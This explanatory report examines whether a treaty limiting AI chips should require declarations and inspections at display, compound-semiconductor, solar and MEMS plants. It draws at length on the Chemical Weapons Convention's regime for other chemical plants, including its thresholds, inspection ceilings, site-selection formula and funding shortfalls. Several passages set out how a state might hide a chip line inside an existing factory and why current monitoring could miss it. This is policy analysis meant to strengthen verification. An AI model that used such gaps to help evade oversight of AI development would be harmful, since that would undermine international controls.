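# Should a treaty on AI chips require declarations and inspections at display, compound-semiconductor, solar and MEMS plants?

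## Why might a treaty on AI chips reach plants that do not make them?

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, and most depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the fab, the plant that makes it, to a data centre where they can monitor how its owner uses it. The scheme would fail if someone made AI chips in a plant that inspectors were not monitoring.

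Fabs are the obvious plants to watch, but plants that make displays, compound semiconductors, solar cells and MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems, which are tiny sensors and moving parts) use some of the same kinds of tools, buildings or skills. Although these "adjacent plants" do not make AI chips, negotiators would have to decide whether a state must report them, open them to inspectors, both or neither.

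### From wafer to AI chip

Production begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines in the fab lay a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive layer, project a circuit pattern onto that layer (lithography) and etch away the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, with cleaning, polishing and measuring in between, and a finished wafer takes around three months. Saws then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies, and each die from a logic wafer is a chip that computes.

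A fast logic die needs a fast supply of data, so an AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers produce the memory dies on separate wafers, thin them, stack them eight or more high and run wiring vertically through the stack. The last big step is advanced packaging, which mounts the logic dies and memory stacks close together on a densely wired base. Testing and assembly into servers follow.

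Few companies can make leading-edge logic, package it, or make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, names TSMC of Taiwan as the maker of almost all advanced logic and the dominant firm in advanced packaging. It counts three makers of HBM and only one maker, ASML of the Netherlands, of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers. High-end logic can also be made without those machines. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, China's several hundred older deep-ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI chips.

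Proposed agreements centre on chips because chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that this makes hardware easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. The reason to start at the fab, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, is that if a treaty catches every new chip where it is made, states have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Searching is the hard part, because small data centres are difficult to find. Using the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, as a unit of computing power, they find that outsiders can mostly detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner makes no effort to hide it, but that detection gets much worse below that size. A hidden chip line, meaning an undeclared line that makes AI chips or a key part of them, would keep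 supplying new chips to those smaller sites.

### The word "potentially"

The question of adjacent plants comes up most directly in a November 2025 draft treaty by members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate tracking and inspections.

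Under Article VI, the Technical Body coordinates monitoring of facilities "producing or potentially producing" AI chips and relevant hardware. The activities covered range from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing and packaging to assembly. The monitoring is meant to track every new AI chip until it is in a declared data centre and to ensure that no unmonitored supply chain develops. Where monitoring is not feasible, AI chip production must stop. The Executive Council may also cap annual output so that no state builds up the capacity to leave the agreement quickly.

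"Producing" covers the plants that make AI chips today, so "potentially producing" has to cover others as well. The drafters left the precise definitions to an annex that they did not write. Read narrowly, the phrase covers fabs that make other advanced chips, such as phone processors, on lines that could take an AI chip design next month. Read broadly, it covers any plant that could make AI chips, or a part of one, after its owner bought some equipment, which might include a large display or MEMS plant.

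The drafters' notes favour the narrow reading. They suggest starting with HBM, logic dies, the later assembly steps and key inputs such as extreme-ultraviolet machines, and expect little spillover onto other products. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version from May, describes Article VI as applying to the few facilities where AI chip production is already concentrated. But the aim of preventing unmonitored supply chains is hard to reconcile with a list of known fabs. A new supply chain would by definition start somewhere else, so the draft needs to address the places where one could start. Politics would shape how it does so as much as engineering, since each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and China could block a definition that included its display industry.

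The draft's other definitions are of limited help. "Advanced computer chips" are integrated circuits made on processes at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node. A node is the industry's label for a generation of chip-making process. Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips, though the number no longer measures any particular feature. Most of what adjacent plants make falls well outside this definition, but the definition classifies products, not what a building could hold. Article VI uses it mainly to regulate trade. Sales of advanced chips other than AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, need authorisation if they go to states outside the agreement, but are unrestricted between members.

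The definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment comes closer to covering plants in adjacent industries. It includes equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and its examples include lithography, deposition, etch and metrology (measuring) tools. Display and MEMS plants buy tools of all these types. Their purchases would be covered if "used to" means "usable for", but not if it means "in use for". Under the broader reading, selling an etching machine to a MEMS plant in another member state would require both US and Chinese agreement, because transfers of this kind need Council consensus under Article VI. The choice between the two readings is also left to the annex.

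Under Article VI, the Technical Body also oversees the change when a monitored chip plant closes or switches to other products, and monitoring then ends. There is no matching rule for a plant that makes solar cells or screens and begins to convert to chips. The drafters do cite a precedent for monitoring plants that have no current role in making the banned item. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated sites that had previously produced missiles.

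Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. MIRI's summary still treats the November 2025 text as the current draft, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts that draft's cap on training compute to study how such an agreement should end. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. By their count, three include inspections of chip fabs and six, including the MIRI draft, track chip production. Their table of production measures has no entry for plants in neighbouring industries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and lists data centres, fabrication facilities and chip stores as the places to inspect.

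### The four industries

Display plants make LCD and OLED screens. They use sheets of glass, the largest about three metres on a side, and build on them the transistors that control each pixel. Their deposition, lithography and etching machines do the same jobs as those in a chip fab, but on far larger sheets and with far coarser patterns, whose features are typically a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide.

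A compound semiconductor, such as gallium nitride or silicon carbide, is made of two or more elements, whereas an ordinary chip uses silicon. Plants that work with these materials make LEDs, lasers, radio amplifiers and the power switches in electric cars. Their most distinctive machine is the epitaxy reactor, which grows a thin crystal layer on a wafer. The wafers, usually 200 millimetres or less in diameter, then go through lithography, etching and metal deposition.

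Solar plants make solar cells from silicon wafers or, in some cases, coated glass. They do most of the processing with furnaces, film-deposition machines, lasers and screen printers, at thousands of wafers an hour. An ordinary cell line needs no fine lithography.

MEMS plants make the motion sensors and microphones in phones, pressure sensors for cars and print heads for inkjet printers. They start from silicon wafers and use the same basic tools as a chip fab, often in older models. They also use deep etchers, which carve moving parts out of the silicon, and bonders, which join wafers face to face.

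### Doing part of the work, or hiding the line

Plants in adjacent industries raise two concerns, which call for different checks. The first is that a plant could do part of the work of making AI chips, such as producing a component or packaging the chips, with tools that it already owns or could buy without attracting notice. This is a greater risk where the plant's tools suit the job, and the four industries differ a lot in how well they do. An inspector would want to see the equipment and what it produces.

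Alternatively, the site could house a hidden chip line that has nothing to do with the plant's normal products, in which case the plant's existing tools would hardly matter. The site would provide cover because it already has a large building with clean rooms, a heavy power supply, regular deliveries of specialty gases, and engineers whose presence needs no explaining. An inspector would want to see the floor space, including the parts that the plant's own business does not seem to need.

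Hiding an AI chip line inside another kind of plant would evade some of the measures already proposed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes surveillance of industrial development to spot the construction of new AI chip fabs, but this could miss a line inside an existing display plant because it involves no new building. Monitoring power use, one of the main signals for finding hidden data centres, would also do little to reveal the line, because a big factory already draws a lot of electricity around the clock.

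Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult. Starting with an existing factory would remove only part of that difficulty, because its owner would still need lithography machines, a working process, and a secret source of HBM and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the difficulty to shrink over time, because a cruder and smaller fab becomes good enough to matter as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power.

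Volume, at least, would not be much of an obstacle to making AI chips at a plant that does not normally make them. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s would need about a week. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the H100's size, so even if two-thirds of the dies failed, 80 wafers would supply the logic for the whole cluster. A large commercial fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Older equipment would make slower chips, which could require several times as many wafers, but the number would still be small. A cluster of 1,600 H100-equivalents is also well below the size that outsiders can reliably find. A regime that looked only for mass production could therefore miss a plant making enough chips for a banned training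 run.

### Four possible obligations

The least burdensome option is to require nothing of adjacent plants. States would instead rely on whistleblowers, controls on chip-making equipment and their own intelligence services. This may be sufficient if the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor without also monitoring adjacent plants.

A treaty could instead require declarations only. Each state would report the location, owner and activity of every plant above some size or capability, and other states could compare these reports with satellite images and sales records. No inspectors would visit the plants, so a state could lie in its report. But a false report would itself violate the treaty, so other states could act on it more easily than on a gap in their knowledge.

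If the treaty added spot checks, inspectors would make short routine visits to some of the declared plants, chosen partly at random and without any accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, combines declarations and spot checks at ordinary chemical plants. The random element is meant to deter cheating, because a state planning a hidden production line could not know which of its plants would be visited.

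The remaining possibility is access only on suspicion, with no routine duties. Article X of the MIRI draft already allows challenge inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The draft defines those activities to include precursor steps under Articles IV to IX, so secret chip production should count. MIRI's summary refers more narrowly to "covered facilities", which might exclude a solar plant that no state ever had to declare, but the draft itself has no such limit.

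The power to make challenge inspections is strong on paper. The host state must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. But a challenger needs a reason to name one factory among many, and without declarations it has less information on which to base one. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and factories would have to share that quota with suspected data centres. Every inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own soil.

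## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention treat ordinary chemical plants?

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also faced an adjacent-plant problem. Thousands of factories make pesticides, dyes, drugs and plastics, and some of them could make chemical weapons, or the ingredients for them, with their existing equipment. The Convention came into force on 29 April 1997, and almost every country has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers it, and its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

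### Three lists and their gaps

The Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. This definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't identify which factories to inspect. Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that the negotiators therefore built routine inspection around three lists, or "schedules", of chemicals that states had developed and made for military purposes.

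Schedule 1 lists weapons such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and a few close precursors. These chemicals have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the mustard gas precursor thiodiglycol, have commercial uses in small quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

The rules get lighter from one schedule of chemicals to the next. States must declare a plant that handles as little as one kilogram a year of the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemical, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a manual from India's National Authority for the officials who escort inspectors. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors can spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site after 48 hours' notice, but only up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site, after 120 hours' notice.

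Lists like these go out of date. Soviet chemists invented the novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, yet most of them were still missing from Schedule 1 when Tucker wrote in 2007. The current schedule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025), has entries for two families of them. The bigger gap for a chip treaty is that a list of chemicals only leads inspectors to plants that admit to making them, and a state that wanted to make sarin in secret would have good reason to avoid those plants.

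### The argument over a fourth class

The negotiators created a catch-all class of "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make organic chemicals that are on none of the convention's schedules. Hart notes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that these plants matter because their owners could reconfigure them at short notice for prohibited purposes. Tucker reports that about 10 to 15 per cent of them have equipment flexible enough to make warfare agents or precursors, whereas most Schedule 2 plants could not make a Schedule 1 chemical. Some OCPFs are therefore more worrying than most Schedule 2 plants.

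States disagreed sharply over routine inspections of plants capable of making chemical weapons, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the US government's commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Some wanted routine inspections at every such plant to deter secret production. Others wanted none, arguing that inspections would hurt the chemical industry and that the plants would be hard to identify.

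The chairman of the negotiations described the dispute in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). The hardest question in verifying the chemical industry had always been "scope", meaning how much of the industry to cover. The extreme positions were known as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The talks produced no consensus, so the chairman wrote a solution himself. He had concluded that nobody could resolve such practical questions in the abstract, but that settling for the least that all sides would accept would damage the treaty. The negotiators had a little practical experience to draw on from a trial inspection of a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility", which Australia had described in a paper to the Conference in February 1992.

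The chairman's solution was to require broad but simple declarations straight away and inspections later. Inspections would begin at the start of the fourth year after the treaty came into force, which turned out to be April 2000, unless the Conference of the States Parties (the meeting of all members) decided otherwise in the third year. This default favoured supporters of inspections, because opponents would have needed a Conference decision to block inspections. The delay gave states time to complete their lists and let the inspectors start with riskier plants. Even before these inspections began, the lists would help a suspicious state identify a site for a challenge inspection.

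### What states declare

The detailed rules are in Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They distinguish a "plant", roughly one production building or workshop, from a "plant site", which is a whole works and may contain several plants. A state must declare a site if either of these was true in the previous calendar year:

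- The whole site made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals. A discrete organic chemical is, roughly, a single identifiable carbon compound, and "unscheduled" means that it is on none of the three lists.
- At least one plant on the site made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The treaty calls this a "PSF chemical".

The figure is lower for PSF chemicals because some chemical weapons contain the same elements. Sarin, for example, contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A plant that already works with these elements is closer to making an agent than one that makes a solvent.

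Sites that made only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt. According to the US analysis, these sites are unlikely to suit chemical weapons work, and exempting them keeps irrelevant petrochemical, munitions and rocket-fuel plants off the list.

The declaration is short. It gives the site's name, operator and address, its main activities in general terms (such as "detergents"), and the approximate number of relevant plants. Output is reported in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or above 10,000. Each PSF plant has an additional range for output under 200 tonnes. The state does not report exact output, product names or equipment. It must submit its first list within 30 days of joining and an update within 90 days of the start of each year. In the United States, firms with nothing new to report can file a "No Changes" form with the Bureau of Industry and Security.

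Part IX also deals with states that struggle to find all their plants. Many states had told the negotiators that they feared breaking the treaty by submitting an incomplete list. A state can therefore ask the Technical Secretariat for help, and the two settle any doubts about completeness by consultation. Other members can obtain the lists on request.

Even this simple trigger is open to dispute, because it applies to chemicals made "by synthesis" and members have long debated whether that includes biological processes, such as those that use enzymes. Hart describes a 2017 survey in which at least 12 of the 32 states that replied had a policy of declaring chemicals made by biochemical or biological processes. One state could therefore declare more plants than another with identical factories. The MIRI draft does not define "potentially producing", which would leave room for much more inconsistency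 of this kind.

### What inspectors may do

Inspections have a higher threshold than declarations. A site qualifies for inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals, or if one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical. The second test is redundant, according to the US analysis, because any site that meets it also meets the first. A site whose only relevant output is 100 tonnes of a PSF chemical must therefore be declared but is not subject to routine inspection. The US government describes the low declaration threshold as a confidence-building measure.

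The Secretariat chooses sites by a weighted random draw. It must notify the state at least 120 hours before the team reaches the site, and the inspection can last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check that the site's activities match the declaration and, in particular, that nobody is making or holding a Schedule 1 chemical there.

The inspectors' powers are modest. The treaty lists areas they may see at a Schedule 3 site, including feed lines, control equipment and waste handling, but it has no such list for an OCPF. The host has a right to managed access even in the declared plants, so it can shield secrets as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. They need the host's agreement to see other parts of the site or to look at records. They may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but samples can leave the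 site only with the host's consent. A site can receive at most two of these inspections a year, not counting challenge inspections.

### The ceiling for each country

Part IX also limits the number of routine inspections that one country can receive in a year. The limit covers Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together. If N is the number of sites of both kinds that the country has declared, then:

maximum inspections per year = min(3 + 0.05N, 20)

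Every country starts with an allowance of three inspections, and every 20 sites it declares add one more. The allowance reaches its cap of 20 at 340 sites (3 + 0.05 × 340 = 20), so declaring more sites than that brings no further inspections.

| Declared sites (N) | Maximum inspections a year | Average gap between visits to a site, at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 years |
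| 340 | 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 years |

According to the US analysis, the purpose was to balance the burden between countries with small and large chemical industries. As a result, inspectors visit a much smaller share of the plants in a large industry than in a small one, which would matter a great deal for a chip treaty that had to cover China.

### One plant, from declaration to report

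A hypothetical British site has three plants. One makes 400 tonnes a year of malathion, an unscheduled insecticide that contains phosphorus and sulfur. The other two together make 900 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals that contain neither element. The site's total of 1,300 tonnes exceeds the 200-tonne threshold, and the malathion plant also exceeds the 30-tonne threshold.

Early in the year the firm reports to the UK National Authority (UKNA), the government office that handles the treaty for British industry, and by the end of March the UK sends its updated list to the OPCW. The entry for this site lists three plants, one of them a PSF plant. It gives total output as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes and PSF output as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, but doesn't name malathion.

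*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms from the British office (UKNA), describes what happens if the draw later picks the site. The UKNA telephones the firm as soon as it hears from the OPCW, at least five days before the visit. Two to four inspectors fly in, usually to the nearest designated airport, where officials check their passports, their instructions and the seals on their equipment. The UKNA's escorts, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, then take them to the site.

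The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours, because the inspectors know little or nothing about the site's processes when they arrive. They may then tour the site before agreeing a plan. In the malathion plant they would typically ask about the size and material of the reactors, whether the plant makes one product or many, and what vapour filters and detectors it has. The firm would need to explain any corrosion-resistant reactors or elaborate ventilation that its products did not seem to require, though the explanation could be innocent. The inspectors may also want to see warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and the first-aid room.

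If the firm is developing a secret process, it can cover equipment, log off computers or let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random. The UKNA advises firms to do this sparingly, because routine concealment arouses suspicion. Inspectors occasionally take samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Tucker wrote in 2007 that they could analyse samples with software that showed them only matches with scheduled chemicals.

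After the walk-round, the inspectors compare the declaration with the previous year's production records. They only need to confirm the total output and the number of plants, whereas at a scheduled site they would try to account for the listed chemical from purchase or production to sale, use or waste. India's National Authority describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

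Within the following 24 hours the team drafts its findings, and the firm can suggest corrections. If the inspectors had counted four plants instead of three, they would record a minor discrepancy to be corrected in the next declaration. Such errors are common at OCPFs. It would be much more serious if the firm refused to show inspectors enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production. The report could then record an "uncertainty", a very rare finding that casts doubt on the whole country's compliance, and in Britain the firm could face prosecution. Normally, the final report follows in about two weeks and the file is closed.

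### The same design for chips

Most parts of this regime have an obvious counterpart in a chip treaty.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Possible counterpart in a chip treaty |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | AI chips |
| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | High-bandwidth memory, logic dies and key chip-making tools |
| OCPFs | Adjacent plants |
| 200-tonne declaration trigger | A test of size or capability |
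| Lower trigger for PSF chemicals | A stricter test for plants with the most useful tools |
| Exemption for hydrocarbons and explosives | Exemption for unsuitable processes, perhaps ordinary solar-cell lines |
| Output in broad ranges, with yearly updates | Floor space or wafer capacity in broad ranges, with yearly updates |
| Check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present | Check that no hidden chip line is present |
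| Optional sampling | Optional examination of wafers and tools |
| Managed access, and records by agreement | Similar protection for designs and process recipes |
| 120 hours' notice, 24 hours on site, two visits a year | Limits to suit the time it takes to search, or to clear, a large factory |
| Ceiling of min(3 + 0.05N, 20) | A limit for each country, not necessarily with the same numbers |
| Three years of declarations before inspections | An initial period of declarations alone |

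The Convention's declaration trigger would carry over to a treaty on AI chips less well than its other parts. The trigger counts tonnes of a product, and in chemistry the product is at least some evidence of what a plant could do. A firm that makes hundreds of tonnes of an organophosphorus insecticide has reactors, raw materials and staff somewhat similar to those needed for a nerve agent. Even in chemistry, though, the evidence is crude. Hart notes that urea plants pose a low risk, yet so many of them met the definition that the OPCW adjusted its selection method to visit fewer of them.

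An adjacent plant's product is a much weaker guide to its ability to make AI chips. A display plant may make a vast area of screens each year on lithography machines much too coarse for advanced logic, while a small MEMS plant may own etchers and wafer bonders useful for stacking memory. A trigger based on output would cover the display plant and could miss the MEMS plant. If the danger is a chip line hidden in a spare hall, inspectors would learn little from the product or its quantity.

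Declarations under a chip treaty would have to cover equipment and floor space instead, and the OCPF declaration covers neither. Under the Convention, inspectors record a site's area and the technical features of its plants only in the report on their visit, so in a country with 1,000 declared sites, collecting most of that information would take decades.

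## What has that regime achieved, and where does it fall short?

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 4,617 OCPFs, and 4,441 of these made enough to qualify for inspection. In its implementation report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 137 OCPF inspections that year, about 3 per cent of the eligible sites. At that pace, inspectors would need 32 years to visit every site once.

Each visit takes little effort. The 137 visits took 1,141 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), or about 8.3 each. A team of two to four people normally has only 24 hours on site, so the total presumably includes travel, preparation and drafting. The OPCW also saves money by combining inspections into a single trip, as it did on 54 missions in 2024.

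Sites that handle scheduled chemicals are far fewer, and inspectors visit some of them much more often:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 20.8 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18.0 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 9.8 | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 8.3 | 32 years |

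This allocation is based on chemicals rather than equipment. Tucker estimated in 2007 that 10 to 15 per cent of OCPFs had equipment flexible enough for weapons work. If that still holds, there are roughly 440 to 670 such sites, and 137 visits a year could reach each one every three to five years. But OCPF declarations do not mention equipment, so the OPCW cannot identify these sites and focus on them. A chip treaty that collected better information could therefore need fewer inspectors.

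The pattern in 2025 was much the same. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports another 200 industry inspections, in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at OCPFs, seven fewer than the year before, while inspections at Schedule 2 sites rose by seven.

### What the inspectors found

In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainty" about compliance at any of the 200 industrial sites they visited. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also visited three OCPFs that did not qualify for inspection.

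The OPCW does not divide the 108 cases by type of site, but only 63 of the 200 inspections were at Schedule 1, 2 or 3 sites. At least 45 of the cases must therefore have been at OCPFs, which is about a third of the 137 OCPF inspections. That is a high rate for a short form, 24 years after these inspections began. A chip treaty that required declarations of equipment and floor space would probably lead to more mistakes, and without visits many of them would go uncorrected. If honest mistakes were frequent, a deliberate omission would also be easier to hide, because an omission would not look suspicious in itself.

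Comparing one state's reports with another's has not worked well either. Members must declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the exporter's figure should match the importer's. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold (70 per cent) showed a discrepancy. A chip treaty might do better with chip-making tools, because they are expensive and have serial numbers, but negotiators should not assume that national records will agree.

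The regime's clearest achievement is giving governments a nearly current register of the world's declared organic chemical plants. No such register existed before the Convention. In 2024 states updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of declarable OCPFs, although only 76 of the 102 states that filed annual declarations on past activities met the deadline. The 99.5 per cent figure leaves out any plant that a state never declared.

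The absence of violations is harder to interpret, partly because inspectors seldom take samples. They took them at six industrial sites in 2024, and at no more than 11 in any year since 2015. Inspectors therefore based almost every conclusion that nothing was wrong on what they saw, what staff told them and the records.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

With so few visits to go round, a lot depends on which sites get them. Earlier versions of the draw picked a country first, giving each the same odds, and then a site within it. A plant in a country with a tiny chemical industry was therefore far more likely to receive a visit than one in a country with hundreds of plants. The method in use since 2012 draws sites directly and gives some weight to risk. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a presentation by two OPCW officials, set out the formula for a site's relevance score,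 known as A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals, including PSF plants.
- M reflects the range in which the site's output falls.
- G reflects the site's main activities, which the state reports as product-group codes.
- P reflects whether the site has a PSF plant (phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine).
- A reflects whether inspectors have been there before.

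The power of 1.5 makes large sites score much higher. If the other factors are equal, a site with three plants scores about 5 times as much as a site with one, and a site with ten plants scores about 32 times as much. Size may indicate reasonably well how much agent a site could make, but it is a poor guide to where a government would hide a production line. A small site with one flexible plant, modest output and no PSF products would score low even if its reactors were well suited to making agent.

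The formula has this weakness because the OPCW can only score what states declare. Factor A comes from the OPCW's own records, but the other four factors come from the declaration. The 2012 method was meant to target inspections better without asking states for more information, which limits how good the targeting can be.

The Secretariat then ranks each country's never-visited sites by score and divides them into thirds. The highest-scoring third goes into Pool A, the middle third into Pool B and the lowest into Pool C, and each pool combines the sites from every country. A fourth pool holds sites that have already had a visit. Gulay and Forman report that the OPCW had a budget for 169 OCPF inspections in 2015 and reserved 20 per cent of them for return visits. Of the remaining 135, it took 85 per cent from Pool A, 10 per cent from Pool B and 5 per cent from Pool C.

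The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) examines how well the methodology worked for the 2022 inspections. It analyses a draw of 162 sites, although that year's budget covered only 110. Sites with an A15 score of 100 or more made up 22 per cent of those open to inspection but received 40 per cent of the planned visits, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to be drawn as sites with lower scores.

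Nearly all of this advantage came from which pool a site was in. The median score was 55 in Pool A, 9 in Pool B and 1 in Pool C, but within a pool, a site's score hardly affected its chances of selection. In Pool A, high-scoring sites made up 37 per cent of the pool and 42 per cent of those selected. Sites scoring below 10 were even more overrepresented, with 14 per cent of the pool and 25 per cent of the visits.

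Low-scoring sites are probably chosen as often as they are because the OPCW also tries to spread visits across countries. Every country with enough unvisited sites contributes the top third of them to Pool A, even if none would rank highly elsewhere. States have also asked the Secretariat to inspect at least half, and preferably 60 per cent, of the countries with eligible sites each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 such countries, or 53 per cent. Spreading visits may be necessary to keep members' support, but it leaves fewer for riskier plants.

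The conflict between balance and risk is getting worse. By 2022 three-quarters of the countries with eligible sites had few or no unvisited sites left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five countries would still have many. Those countries have the largest industries, so the treaty's annual ceiling of 20 inspections is most likely to apply to them. In the 2022 draw some countries reached their limit, and the Secretariat gave their surplus inspections to other countries.

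### Fewer inspections and less money

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. Members have since argued about whether to return to 241.

India has pressed for 241 inspections a year. In *Administrative and Financial Matters* (2025), its delegation to the OPCW told the Executive Council that it regretted that the draft budget allowed for only 210 inspections in 2026, and argued that 241 would fit within a budget that did not grow in cash terms. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the delegation then told the Conference of the States Parties that 241 had been the established practice before the pandemic, and urged the Secretariat to carry out that many in 2027. Britain welcomed the planned return to 241 and asked for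 adequate resources.

In November 2025 the Conference settled on 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its budget decision (OPCW, 2025) sets aside about €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027. The extra €1 million is a very rough guide to the cost of 31 more inspections, since inflation and other verification work must account for some of it. The 2027 funding is preliminary and may change after a review in 2026.

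The difference between 200 and 241 inspections matters little for OCPFs. If the OPCW returned to its 2015 allocation of 169 OCPF visits, the average gap between visits would fall from 32 years to 26, which would hardly affect a government's decision about whether to hide a production line.

The OPCW may not complete even the lower number of 210 inspections. It had completed 45 by early March 2026, and its Director-General warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from finishing the rest. The Executive Council adopted a decision on a draft 2027 budget on 7 October, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*.

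The shortage became acute six weeks later. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted her as ordering every branch of the Secretariat to use the pause to review its plans for 2027. The 241 inspections are therefore in doubt.

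An inspectorate for AI chips could face the same problem. In MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition. If they also paid most of the inspectorate's costs, either could halt inspections everywhere by withholding its share, without refusing inspectors entry or openly breaking the treaty. Negotiators could reduce this risk by having members pay several years in advance, or by funding inspections from a fee on each AI chip.

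### Deterrence, or the wrong places?

Supporters of the regime read its clean record as a sign that it works. They argue that the chance of a visit deters governments from misusing commercial plants, and that years of declarations and visits show what normal industry looks like, so anything odd would stand out. Governments are the main advocates of this view. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* calls industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" that ensures compliance and lays the foundation for trust between members.

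On the opposite reading, a government with a secret weapons programme would keep it well away from any declared commercial plant, so inspectors would find nothing at these plants however many they visited.

Clean inspection results cannot rule out violations at a few sites. Suppose that inspectors make 137 visits a year, that each of the 4,441 eligible sites is equally likely to be visited, and that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If one site were making a chemical weapon, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of catching it in a year and a 15 per cent chance over five years. If 95 sites were cheating, inspectors would still have about one chance in twenty of missing all of them in a year. Over ten years, with no site visited twice, they would have about the same chance of missing all the violations if eight sites were cheating.

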